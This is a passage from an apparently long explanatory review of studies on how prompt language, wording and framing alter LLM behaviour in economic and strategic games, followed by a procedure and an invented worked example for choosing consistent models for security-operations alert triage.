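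In that game, messages raised Llama's penalties in Vietnamese but lowered them in Arabic and, by more, in most of the English experiments. GPT-4o's penalties generally rose slightly in all three languages. In the Battle of the Sexes, Llama did as well or better with messages in Vietnamese, and often slightly worse with them in English and Arabic. Messages could therefore help Llama in one language and harm it in another, and the pattern reversed between the two games.

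The researchers conclude that communication can reinforce biases as well as help agents coordinate. Llama's results in the Prisoner's Dilemma suggest that it can also shrink a difference between languages. Messages raised Llama's penalties in Vietnamese and lowered them in English and Arabic. The Vietnamese penalties were still the lowest of the three, so these changes brought the languages closer together.

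Native speakers reviewed the translations, but each language had only one wording. If the Arabic prompts came from FAIRGAME's published template, they also contained the reversed goal. The reversal would matter more for comparing Arabic with English than for comparing Arabic games with and without messages.

### One model against itself in two languages

A more direct test is to let two copies of a model play each other in different languages, with one reading the game in German, for example, and the other in English. Cheng, Gaber and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Issue*, did this in August with three small open-weight models: Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen3 4B and Ministral 3 3B. If the language made no difference, the two copies would win about equally often.

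The eight languages were English, Arabic, German, Spanish, French, Hebrew, Malay and Chinese. The six games came from TextArena, an open-source collection of text-based games:

- Colonel Blotto, in which each player divides 20 units among three battlefields over several rounds
- Nim, in which players take objects from piles and whoever takes the last one wins
- tic-tac-toe
- SimpleTak, in which players try to connect two opposite edges of a four-by-four board
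- Kuhn poker, which uses only a Jack, a Queen and a King
- a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with messages.

The researchers tested all 28 pairs of the eight languages and also paired each language with itself, for 36 pairings. They ran 400 games for each assignment of the two sides, or 36 × 2 × 400 = 28,800 games per model and game, and 518,400 in total.

For two languages A and B, the win-loss margin is

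Δ(A, B) = (wins for A − losses for A) / number of games.

If English wins 420 of 800 games against Hebrew, loses 300 and draws 80, its margin is (420 − 300)/800 = 0.15. Each language plays both sides, so the advantage of moving first cancels out. A language's strength is its average margin against the other seven, and the language gap is the strongest language's average minus the weakest one's. The gap is 0 if all languages are equally strong and 2 if one language wins every game and another loses every game.

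| Language gap in | Gemma | Qwen | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 0.44 | 1.48 | 1.28 |
| Nim | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| SimpleTak | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Average of the six games | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

English was the strongest language on average for all three models, and Hebrew was always among the weakest. Most of the gaps are far too large to be due to chance. If all eight languages were equally strong, this many games would typically produce a gap of no more than about 0.04. Only Gemma's gap in Nim and Qwen's in the Prisoner's Dilemma are clearly within that range.

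The gaps are harder to compare between games, because the scoring can magnify a small advantage. If a Blotto match goes to whoever wins more of its nine rounds, a player that wins 60 per cent of rounds will win 73 per cent of matches. A player also loses immediately if it makes an invalid move and fails to correct it. In Blotto, the units must add up to exactly 20, so part of the gap could come from arithmetic or formatting mistakes.

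In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the winner is the player with more points, so a player that always defects can never lose, while two players that always cooperate only draw. A model may therefore do better in one language because it exploits its opponent more in that language. Ministral's gap of 0.74 shows that its behaviour depends on the language, but doesn't necessarily show that its skill depends on it.

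### Bluffing and Nim

A model can also be equally strong in two languages but behave differently in them. In Kuhn poker, betting with the Jack is a bluff because the Jack is the lowest card. Qwen bluffed with it 22.5 per cent of the time in Spanish and 47.4 per cent in Arabic, yet its language gap in the game was only 0.13. Gemma almost never bluffed in any language, but it bet with the Queen 41.6 per cent of the time in Malay and 63.3 per cent in Hebrew.

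Nim is more informative about skill because it has a complete solution. A player writes the size of each pile in binary and counts the ones in each column. A position is lost for the player about to move if every column has an even number of ones, assuming that the opponent plays perfectly. The games started with piles of 3, 4 and 5:

| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
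| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the middle column is odd. Taking two objects from the pile of 3 leaves 1, 4 and 5, which makes all the columns even. This is the only winning move of the twelve legal first moves, so a player choosing at random would find it 8.3 per cent of the time.

Gemma found it in more than 99 per cent of games in every language. Qwen found it in 80.8 per cent of games in English, 74.3 in Chinese, 24.6 in French, 10.5 in Arabic and 4.0 in Hebrew, where its rate was lower than random choice would produce. Ministral's rate was 34.6 per cent in English and 8.0 in Arabic.

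Cheng and colleagues also counted how often the models named the winning strategy. Qwen named it about as often in French as in English, but made the right first move less than a third as often in French, so knowing the strategy's name was evidently not enough to carry it out. Ministral named the strategy far less in Arabic and Hebrew than in the other languages. About 70 per cent of its Arabic mentions came from the 3.7 per cent of games in which it had switched to the Latin alphabet while reasoning. The researchers interpret this as knowledge that the model can reach through one language but not another. But the count is a rough measure, because a model could apply a strategy without naming it.

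Their account of spatial reasoning is less convincing. They report that models reading non-Latin scripts tended to lose tic-tac-toe through columns and diagonals, which are harder to see than rows when a board is written out line by line. In Gemma's games, diagonals accounted for 45.3 per cent of losses in Arabic and 43.3 per cent in Hebrew, compared with 36.7 per cent in English. But script doesn't explain the differences between languages, because the share was even higher in Spanish (47.0 per cent) and Malay (50.3 per cent), which both use the Latin alphabet.

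### Reasoning in a different language

The researchers then separated the language of the game from the language in which the model reasons. German was Gemma's weakest language in tic-tac-toe, with an average margin of −0.22, and English was its strongest, with 0.25. When Gemma read the game in German but reasoned in English, its margin rose to 0.20. The share of the gap that it recovered is

(0.20 + 0.22) / (0.25 + 0.22) = 89.4 per cent.

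In SimpleTak, the same change recovered 60.5 per cent.

This is the study's best evidence that language itself matters. The German description of the game stayed the same, so a bad translation is unlikely to explain most of the loss. The instruction to reason in another language did change the prompt, but reasoning in Spanish recovered only 17.0 per cent in tic-tac-toe and 11.6 per cent in SimpleTak. The improvement therefore seems to come from reasoning in English rather than from the changed instruction.

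The remedy doesn't work equally well everywhere. In Kuhn poker, Gemma was weakest in Chinese and strongest in Spanish, but reasoning in French helped more than reasoning in Spanish (49.3 per cent against 37.6). The whole gap was only 0.05, so these percentages correspond to very small differences.

### Do better models vary less between languages?

Cheng and colleagues compared the game results with scores on two multilingual tests, Global MMLU (exam questions) and Belebele (reading comprehension). Each model tended to do better in the games in languages where it had higher test scores. The correlations were between 0.73 and 0.92 for Global MMLU and between 0.71 and 0.79 for Belebele. With eight languages, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so the lowest are barely significant.

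Gemma had the lowest average score on Global MMLU (49.9 per cent), but its strength in the games varied least between languages. Qwen had the highest average (61.9 per cent), and its strength varied most. The researchers conclude that competence and consistency are separate qualities.

Three models are too few to establish this, and the other test, Belebele, showed the opposite: Gemma had the highest average (78.7 per cent) and Qwen the lowest (75.3). The spread of scores between languages was more informative than the average. On both tests, the standard deviation was lowest for Gemma and highest for Qwen, the same order as in the games. A buyer who wants to predict how much a model's play depends on language should probably check how much its test scores vary between languages.

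The amount of web text in each language also correlated with strength, at 0.79 on average, but with clear exceptions. Malay was stronger than Hebrew for every model despite having less text, perhaps because Malay shares an alphabet with English. All three models are small, and the researchers caution that larger ones may behave differently.

### Checking the translations

For the six games in the experiment, GPT-5.2 translated the English templates and Google Translate translated the results back. Native speakers then checked whether the translations preserved the game. The paper reports that three native speakers rarely found substantial problems, but it is unclear whether a native speaker of the relevant language reviewed each of the seven translations.

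The researchers also released machine translations of 65 games into many other languages. Before translation, their software replaces text that must stay the same, such as the names of moves, with markers, and it restores the text afterwards. A language model then looks for changes in meaning, and a more capable model confirms them. In six languages that the researchers audited closely, this process found ten real mistranslations in 390 combinations of game and language. One reversed the objective of a game, much like the fault in FAIRGAME's prompts. All ten were in games outside the sample that people had inspected by hand, so that smaller review missed them.

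Researchers who can't read a language can check a translation by translating it back into English, but this can raise many false alarms. It flagged 317 differences in the Twi translations, essentially none of them real, because the translation back into English was unreliable. A language model that read the original and the translation together did much better if it judged one sentence at a time. When it judged many at once, it caught only about a third of the errors the researchers had planted.

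These checks make it less likely that a mistranslation caused the results, but they don't measure how much rewording alone would change them. Each language had one version of the rules, so when two copies played each other in the same language, both read identical text. Those games show how much results vary by chance. A match between copies given differently worded English rules would have shown how much of the gap wording can produce.

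The translations also left the names of moves in English, so a model playing in Chinese still had to answer "[Cooperate]" or "[Defect]". Some of English's advantage may come from having the whole prompt in one language.

### Bargaining in English, Gujarati, Hindi and Punjabi

*The Language of Bargaining* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, January 2026) kept the rules in English to avoid translation errors and told agents to "speak and bargain only in" Gujarati, Hindi or Punjabi and to "negotiate accordingly". The English agents received no such instruction. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku) played each other in every pairing. Each pairing played three games 30 times in each language, which gives 4,320 runs in total, or 360 per game and language.

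In the ultimatum game, one agent proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second agent rejects it, both get nothing.

| | English | Gujarati | Hindi | Punjabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games that ended in acceptance | 93.1% | 84.4% | 88.3% | 86.7% |
| Average first offer, out of about 100 | 43.3 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 38.0 |

Four languages form six pairs, so the researchers adjusted for multiple testing with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which multiplies the smallest of the six p-values by 6, the next by 6/2, the third by 6/3 and so on. The p-value for acceptance in Punjabi compared with English rises from 0.0045 to 0.0135, which is still significant. Acceptance in Gujarati also differed significantly from English (p = 0.0015), but acceptance in Hindi did not (p = 0.058). Punjabi offers were lower than those in each of the other languages, with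 adjusted p-values below 0.001. Negotiations were significantly longer in all three Indian languages than in English, by about half a turn.

In the second game, a buyer and a seller negotiated a price. The language had no significant effect on how they divided the gains, although negotiations took longer in Punjabi than in English (3.4 rounds against 3.1). The published counts include 350 English games but only 308 Punjabi ones, and the paper doesn't explain why. If the missing games include failed negotiations, the reported acceptance rates of nearly 100 per cent in the Indian languages are too high.

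In the third game, agents exchanged two kinds of resources. They traded about 16 units in English and between 18 and 19 in the other languages, a significant difference. Sinha and colleagues interpret the extra trading as richer exploration in a cooperative task. But the two agents' payoffs always added up to 60, so however much they traded, one could gain only at the other's expense.

The comparison with English is also flawed because the Indian-language agents received an extra sentence that named a language and asked them to negotiate accordingly. That sentence could lead a model to imitate a stereotype. A fair English baseline would have told the agents to bargain only in English.

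### How far rewording changed the bargaining results

The researchers repeated the ultimatum game with two new phrasings of the extra sentence and with a version written in the language itself. This is the only study described here that combines several languages with several wordings. The table gives the percentage of games in which the offer was accepted.

| Wording | English | Gujarati | Hindi | Punjabi |
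|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 84.4 | 88.3 | 86.7 |
| First rephrasing | 93.3 | 78.3 | 87.5 | 70.0 |
| Second rephrasing | 93.3 | 73.3 | 89.2 | 75.8 |
| Written in the language itself | 91.9 | 75.3 | 83.7 | 68.9 |

English had the highest acceptance rate every time, so the direction of the effect is fairly robust, but its size varied with the wording. The difference between English and Punjabi was 6 points with the original sentence and 23 with the first rephrasing. Rewording the Punjabi instruction lowered acceptance by more than switching from English to Punjabi did with the original sentence.

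Other findings were less consistent across wordings. With the first rephrasing, no language had significantly longer negotiations than English. When the instruction was written in the language being tested, negotiations in all three Indian languages were significantly shorter than in English. Punjabi agents made the lowest average offers with every wording, but the difference from English was significant with only two of the four. According to the paper, the relative behaviour replicates consistently, which is true of the acceptance rates but not of the length of negotiations.

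The correction used earlier for chance variation between repetitions also works for variation between wordings. It subtracts the average variance between wordings, divided by the number of wordings, from the variance of the language averages. After this correction, the standard deviation between languages in the table above is about 8 percentage points, compared with 5 between wordings of the same language, so language had the larger influence.

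But the English figures may be stable only because the wording never changed. If the English agents still had no instruction about language, their prompt had nothing to rephrase, and their four results are repetitions of the same test. Among the three Indian languages, I roughly estimate a standard deviation of 6 points for language and the same for wording, though the wording figure includes some chance variation. A study of these languages that used only one wording could easily mistake the effect of a phrase for the effect of a language.

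### Forty descriptions of the same game

Some studies have measured the effect of wording without varying the language. In June 2026, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans wrote 40 descriptions of each of seven economic games for *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*. The descriptions differed in story and style but kept the same actions and payoffs. The researchers examined whether a model's behaviour under some descriptions predicts its behaviour under another.

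1. They vary the payoffs, such as the sum to be divided, and record the model's choices under each description.
2. They fit a linear formula that predicts the choices from the payoffs alone, using data from several descriptions.
3. They fit a second formula using only data from a new description.
4. They apply both formulas to further choices under the new description, and calculate the total variation distance between the two sets of prediction-choice pairs.

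If a model offers 40 per cent of the money under the first descriptions and 50 per cent under the new one, the first formula will predict offers that are too low. A distance of 0 means the first formula works as well as the new one. The largest possible distance is 1.

The average distance was 0.349 for four models from the GPT, Gemma and Llama families. It was 0.05 for choices between lotteries, but 0.46 to 0.53 for the four games about sharing and trust. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average from 0.373 to 0.326. The distance fell greatly in games with an explicit payoff table but rose in the ultimatum game. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, was close to the best of the other models in the three games it played.

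These distances can't be compared with the differences between languages reported above, because the total variation distance there compared how often an agent chose each action. Here, the choices are the same in both sets of pairs and only the predictions differ. The distance also doesn't reflect how far apart two predictions are, so predicting 40 instead of 50 can count as much as predicting 40 instead of 90.

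### Business partners and friends

Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, proposed a simpler score in July. It compares how often a model chooses each action under two descriptions of the same game:

R = 1 − D / log 2,

where D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions lie from their average. R is 1 if the model behaves identically under both descriptions and 0 if it never makes the same choice.

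The researchers did not run any models themselves but read cooperation rates off the charts of a 2024 study by Lore and Heydari, which presented social dilemmas either as a business meeting or as a conversation between friends. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated in none of 300 games between business people and in about 99 per cent of those between friends. LLaMa-2's rate rose from 3 to 91 per cent, and GPT-3.5's from 9 to 32 per cent.

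Averaged over four games, the published R is 0.65 for GPT-4, 0.73 for LLaMa-2 and 0.97 for GPT-3.5. These scores make the models look more robust than they were, because the researchers reduced all the effects by 30 per cent as a cautious test of whether their conclusion would survive. Without that reduction, GPT-4's average is 0.50, and its score in the Prisoner's Dilemma is 0.05. GPT-3.5 scores well mainly because it rarely cooperated under either description.

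This is also a poor baseline for translation. The friends in the second story were aiming for a compromise, which gives the agent a reason to cooperate that the business story lacks. A translator tries to preserve the story, so a translation should be compared with a paraphrase that also preserves it.

### Which effects can be compared

When an agent has two possible actions, a common measure is the difference between two rates. The table shows the lowest and highest rates in several of these comparisons.

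| What changed | Behaviour | Rates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language (eight) | Qwen bluffing with the Jack, from Cheng and colleagues | 22.5%, 47.4% | 25 points |
| Language (four) | Acceptance with the original wording, from Sinha and colleagues | 84.4%, 93.1% | 9 points |
| Wording (four) | Acceptance in Punjabi, from Sinha and colleagues | 68.9%, 86.7% | 18 points |
| Story (two) | GPT-3.5 cooperating, from Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues | 8.7%, 32.3% | 24 points |
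| Story (two) | GPT-4 cooperating, from Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues | 0%, 98.7% | 99 points |

Only the two bargaining rows use the same models and the same game, so only they allow a direct comparison of language and wording. The range also tends to be larger across eight versions of a prompt than across two.

The choice of model may matter more than the language or the wording. In an October study, *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) had eight models play the Centipede Game. Two players take turns, and on each turn a player either takes 75 per cent of a growing pot, which ends the game, or passes. After six passes, both players get nothing in one version of the game and split the pot equally in the other. The study used one prompt instructing the model to choose as a participant and another instructing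 it to predict what a participant would choose.

The models differed greatly, but each played similarly with both prompts. GPT-5.1 always passed in the version with an equal split, while GPT-5.4 took the money from the third turn on. This fits the payoff-scaling study, in which the choice of model mattered far more than language alone. However, Saponara and colleagues base their comparison on plotted curves and don't calculate how much of the variance each factor explains. Three of the eight models passed a test of the rules less than 23 per cent of the time, so their consistency may have little to do with understanding the game.

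The same models were less stable in a task where they divided points between themselves and someone else. The change of prompt switched GPT-5.4's choices from selfish to generous, and reversing the order of the options shifted several models' answers. Stability under rewording in one game is therefore weak evidence of stability in another.

### A defect or a different norm

If an effect of language remains after these checks, one can interpret it as a defect or as a reflection of different social norms. In Nim it is clearly a defect, because Qwen played worse than random in Hebrew and social norms don't explain that. The same is true of tic-tac-toe, where switching Gemma's reasoning to English restored most of its strength.

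Bargaining games and social dilemmas have no single correct answer. People in different societies may have different ideas of a fair offer, and a model trained on their writing could learn those ideas along with the language. If so, an agent that bargains differently in Punjabi may be doing what its users expect, and forcing it to behave as it does in English would impose one group's norms on another.

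The evidence for this view is weak. If models had learned a norm from a language, its effect should persist when the prompt is paraphrased, but paraphrasing greatly changed the size of the bargaining effects and reversed one of them. Such a norm should also shift different models in the same direction, but the payoff-scaling study found no language that made models in general much more cooperative. The gap between English and Punjabi offers was smallest, at 1.6 points, when the instruction was in Punjabi. The larger gaps appeared with English instructions that named Punjabi, as expected if the models were imitating an English-language stereotype. Sinha and colleagues say that their results are not evidence about real people's negotiating habits or cultural norms.

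A proper test would compare models with people who played the same game in the same language. Saponara and colleagues had such data for one experiment, but not in several languages. In it, people responded to the different endings of the Centipede Game, while most models hardly did.

Dong and colleagues assume that the user's interests depend only on the payoffs, and that each set of payoffs has a single best way to act. An agent that always serves the user must then behave identically under every description of the game. If its behaviour changes, it is acting against the user's interests under at least one description. The conclusion follows, but the two sides disagree about the first assumption. Someone who defends different norms would reject it, because they think that what counts as a good outcome depends on the people involved.

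Even then, the language of the prompt is a poor guide to those people. Spanish speakers in Madrid and Lima may have different norms, and an analyst in Hanoi may write prompts in English. If an agent should follow local norms, a description of the people and their expectations would be a better guide than the language of the rules.

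## Choosing a model for security work

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches a company's systems for attacks. A single accuracy figure won't show whether a language model gives the SOC's night shift the same advice as its day shift, or the Paris office the same advice as the Hanoi office. Proverbio and colleagues offer their stability scores as a guide for companies choosing a model, and make four recommendations.

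For work that needs repeatable answers, such as incident-response playbooks, alert triage and configuration advice, the researchers recommend models with low I_V and V_R, naming GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. For red-team exercises and threat hunting (looking for intruders that no alert has revealed), they suggest more variable models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Mistral Large, with people overseeing the output. Organisations that work in several languages should test a model in each one. No language model should serve as a stand-alone optimiser in a critical system, where rule-based programs or agents trained by reinforcement learning are more predictable.

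This approach has merit because it matches the amount of variation to the task instead of treating stability as good everywhere. It also makes use of agents that depart from equilibrium, which may imitate human attackers better than a solver does because those attackers are not perfectly rational either. The researchers advise security teams to run candidate models through the relevant games and languages themselves rather than trust the published ranking. On this reading, the test matters more than the four named models, which only illustrate it. Repeating a game thousands of times also takes few resources and requires no confidential logs.

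### The named models

GPT-4o is a poor example of a stable model. Its C_I of 1 in the zero-sum game was the worst among the four models, meaning that its play in that game depended most on the language. This would be a concern for a company that wanted configuration advice in five languages.

The researchers cite I_V and V_R in their advice on repeatable work, and GPT-4o did have the lowest I_V in the zero-sum game, at 0.79. But by the same score, Llama (0.90), which they recommend for its stability, varied more than Mistral (0.87), which they recommend for its variability. The advice fits the Prisoner's Dilemma results better, but the researchers don't explain why triage should resemble that game more than the zero-sum game, which they use to represent intrusion detection.

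The red-team advice has a different problem, because a model with a high I_V can still propose the same attack every time someone reruns an exercise. Its results may vary only between scenarios. A red team needs many different attacks that would work, and none of the scores measures whether a model can produce them.

The models are also out of date. The study used February 2025 versions of the GPT and Claude models, and it lists Mistral Large only as "mistral-large-latest". The provider can point this alias to a newer version, so anyone who repeats the study using the same name may be testing a different model.

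Newer models need their own tests. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Overall reliability improved only slightly in that period, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. A buyer therefore can't assume that the newest or largest model is the steadiest.

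### From matrix games to security work

Proverbio and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no real networks or adversaries. Nobody appears to have checked since then whether a model's stability in matrix games predicts its stability in triage or any other security task. A simple check would be to measure a dozen or more models on both and see whether the rankings agree. Until someone does this, a good game score is a weak reason to choose a model for a SOC.

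Studies of security tasks give more direct evidence. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, had models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral extract facts from 350 reports on hacking groups. They warn that an analyst who asks the same question twice may patch two different vulnerabilities. The models were inconsistent and overconfident, so a team could not rely on their stated confidence to filter out bad answers. Precision (the share of extracted items that were correct) was also lower on longer texts. It was 0.76 on these reports, which averaged 3,009 words, compared with 0.83 to 0.89 in earlier studies that used sentences or short paragraphs.

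A model can also be consistently wrong. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, gave a dated snapshot of GPT-4.1 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from attacks. The model could search the surrounding logs before dismissing an alert or escalating it to an analyst. The researchers compared five common ways of organising the investigation, and all five missed at least 40.4 per cent of the attacks. When the searches found no records, four of the five dismissed at least 88 per cent of the attacks, although an empty result may only mean the model searched in the wrong place. Each approach examined each alert once, so the study doesn't measure repeatability, but an error with such a regular cause would probably recur on a second run.

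One of the five approaches ran three investigations and took the majority decision. It missed 54.2 per cent of the attacks, while the simplest approach, a single pass with a few searches, missed 40.4 per cent. The two also differed in temperature and number of searches, so voting may not be the cause, but arithmetic shows how it can do harm. If a model has a 40 per cent chance of catching a particular attack in one run, the chance that at least two of three independent runs catch it is

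3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 35 per cent.

The vote makes the decision more repeatable but also wrong more often. It improves detection only for attacks that the model catches more than half the time.

Disagreement between approaches can be a more useful signal than agreement. Escalating an alert whenever any of the five approaches did would have caught 199 of the 225 attacks (88 per cent), compared with 60 per cent for the best single approach. It would also have raised 143 false alarms among the 1,022 harmless alerts.

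### Repeated runs on real tasks

Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, on GAIA and on a simulated customer-service desk. If p is the share of successful runs on a task, their consistency score for that task is

(2p − 1)².

An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that always succeeds scores 1. The score depends on the ratio of the agent's variance to the largest possible variance, so unlike FAIRGAME's scores it doesn't change when you add another model to the comparison. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy. Chance also inflates the score, because an agent that succeeds half the time at random will average 0.2 over five runs instead of 0.

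Recording only success or failure leaves out much of what an agent did. In *Same Patient, Different Order* (September 2026), Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues examined the actions of clinical agents. The agents read patient records and filed orders for tests, drugs and referrals, much as a security agent might isolate a computer or disable an account. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, each attempted 50 tasks five times at each of two temperatures, for 1,000 runs in all.

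| Number of tasks in which | Qwen, 0.05 | Qwen, 0.7 | Llama, 0.05 | Llama, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least one run filed an order | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| the orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| some runs filed an order and others did not | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| the medical code, value, drug or dose differed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| the pass/fail verdict differed | 0 | 0 | 8 | 21 |

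All rows count only tasks with at least one order. At the higher temperature, Qwen's orders differed in ten tasks, but no verdict changed. Across all four columns, the orders changed and the verdict didn't in 38 tasks, and 36 of those failed every time, so these figures do not show that good agents succeed while giving inconsistent orders. Both models were compressed to run on a single consumer graphics card, and the researchers caution that the rates don't generalise.

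The benchmark's method applies to security work better than its numerical results do. Logs don't record orders that an agent failed to give, so a test has to look for actions that occurred in some runs and not in others. The test environment also needs to return realistic errors. The benchmark reported success for any order in a readable format, including orders sent to an address that the real record server rejected, so the agents had no reason to correct them.

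Counting the tasks whose results ever differ makes an agent look less consistent the more times it is run. Suppose an agent isolates a computer in 90 per cent of runs and does nothing in the rest. The chance of seeing both outcomes is 27 per cent with three runs, 41 per cent with five and 65 per cent with ten. Bellibatlu and colleagues also solve this problem, by measuring the share of pairs of runs that differ. For this agent, that share has an expected value of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent however many runs there are. In the clinical study, the share rose with temperature from 8 to 29 per cent for Qwen and from 33 to 78 per cent for Llama.

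### The steps an agent takes

Two runs can reach the same result by different routes, which matters if an auditor has to follow what the agent did. *Consistency as a Testable Property*, a June working paper by Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026), compared the trajectories (sequences of actions) of two agents, GPT-5-mini in OpenAI's Codex software and Kimi-K2 in the open-source OpenHands. The tasks were repairing software (500 tasks), transforming data (64) and calling functions (500), with three trials per prompt. The researchers reworded prompts, translated them into another language and back, or added irrelevant text. In other tests, they changed the working environment but not the task.

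Rewording usually left agreement on pass or fail between 0.75 and 0.90, while changes to the environment could disrupt results much more. When Kimi-K2 had to fetch a software fault's description from an issue tracker instead of reading it in the prompt, its success rate was only 25 per cent. Its mix of actions stayed similar (0.93, where 1 means identical), but their order did not (0.55). When the function-calling tasks required answers in XML format instead of JSON, Kimi-K2's success rate was 0.1 per cent because its XML had missing brackets and mismatched tags. Security tools exchange data in many formats, so a SOC should test the ones it uses.

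The ordering score needs careful interpretation because it can be higher for two runs with opposite outcomes than for two with the same outcome. It is calculated by dividing the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other by the length of the longer sequence, then subtracting the result from 1. Suppose an agent searches the logs, looks up an address and isolates the computer. If a second run swaps the first two steps, the score is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. If the second run keeps the first two steps in order but closes the alert instead of isolating the computer, the score is 0.67. Raj and colleagues also use a version that gives later steps more weight, which suits triage better, but a security team should still compare the final actions separately.

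High trajectory scores don't indicate good work either. On the data tasks, GPT-5-mini's mix of actions was almost constant (0.96 to 0.98) but its accuracy was low, which the researchers interpret as being consistently wrong. Their significance test is little help in choosing a model, because a buyer needs to know whether an agent is consistent enough for the job, while the test's null hypothesis is *perfect* consistency, which a single disagreement refutes.

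### A selection procedure

The following procedure combines these studies with the lessons from the games.

1. Define the task, the right answers and the amount of variation it needs. Triage needs the same right answer every time. A red-team exercise needs variety among attacks that would work, so count the different working attacks in, say, twenty runs. A monitoring schedule needs an unpredictable draw from well-chosen probabilities, and the measure for that is exploitability.
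2. Collect test cases from the organisation's own records, at full length and in the formats its tools use. Include enough real attacks, because a model that dismisses everything looks accurate when attacks are rare.
3. Fix the whole system: a dated model version, the sampling settings where the provider allows them, the prompt and the tools. With the same version of GPT-4.1, the share of missed attacks in the study by Tsegai and colleagues ranged from 3 per cent, with a method of their own design, to 70 per cent.
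4. Verify the translations. Have someone who knows both the language and the task compare every goal, number and label with the original. Then ask the model, in each language, which of two outcomes it should prefer. This would probably have exposed the reversed goal in FAIRGAME's Arabic and Chinese prompts.
5. Write several wordings in every language, including the original one.
6. Run a pilot, and use its variance to calculate how many cases and repetitions the comparison needs. Spread the runs over busy and quiet hours. At temperature zero, Bellibatlu and colleagues got identical text from a server that handled one request at a time, but with other traffic on the server the text varied in 4 of 12 tests.
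7. Report accuracy, within-scenario variance and the effect of language separately, each with an interval. Subtract the part of the language effect that chance and wording would produce. If the agent takes actions, also report how often two runs take different ones.
8. Set absolute limits before seeing the results, and reject any model that exceeds one, even if its competitors are worse. Rabanser and colleagues suggest minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent leaves a trial environment, with stricter ones for agents that act without human approval. They also keep safety out of their overall average, so that good behaviour in 99 per cent of cases can't make up for a catastrophe in the rest.
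9. Retest after every change to the model, prompt or tools, and at regular intervals in between.

### An invented choice between two models

A security operations center (SOC) that works in English and French is choosing between two models for an agent that will label alerts as urgent or not. It takes 200 past alerts that came from real attacks and writes two wordings of the instructions in each language. Each model labels every alert five times with each wording, for a total of 4,000 runs per model. Assume for simplicity that the wording makes no difference and that both models raise an acceptable number of false alarms on harmless alerts.

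In both languages, Model P labels 170 of the attacks urgent in every run and never labels the other 30 urgent. Model Q always labels 180 of them urgent. It labels the other 20 urgent in 80 per cent of runs in English and 60 per cent in French. The brackets in the table give 95 per cent intervals, calculated over alerts because runs on the same alert are not independent.

| | Limit | P, either language | Q, English | Q, French |
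|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed | at most 5% | 15% (10.1 to 19.9) | 2% (1.0 to 3.0) | 4% (2.2 to 5.8) |
| Within-alert variance | at most 0.05 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.024 |
| Agreement between two runs | at least 90% | 100% | 96.8% (95.3 to 98.3) | 95.2% (93.2 to 97.2) |

The second and third rows set the same limit, because agreement is 1 minus twice the variance. The SOC also allows the share of missed attacks to differ between the languages by at most 4 points. The difference is 0 for P and 2 points (interval 0.8 to 3.2) for Q.

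P misses the same 30 attacks on every run, three times as many as the SOC allows. Running it again or taking a majority vote would not catch them, and an intruder who learned which kinds of attack P misses could use those kinds to avoid detection. A buyer who looked only at stability would still choose P, because it scores best on every measure of stability.

Q meets every limit in English. In French its estimated miss rate of 4 per cent is within the limit, but the interval extends to 5.8 per cent, so the SOC can't yet be confident that the true rate is low enough. Even unlimited runs on the same 200 alerts would only lower the upper end of the interval to 5.7 per cent, because most of the uncertainty comes from which attacks are in the sample. If the miss rate stayed at 4 per cent, the SOC would need about 650 attack alerts to bring the upper end down to 5 per cent.

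The sensible decision is to start using Q for English alerts, leave French alerts to analysts and collect more French test cases. If the SOC runs Q three times on each English alert and escalates when any run labels it urgent, the chance of missing each of the 20 attacks on which Q's labels vary between runs falls from 20 per cent to 0.2³ = 0.8 per cent, provided the runs are independent. This rule would also raise more false alarms, which the SOC would have to measure again before adopting it.
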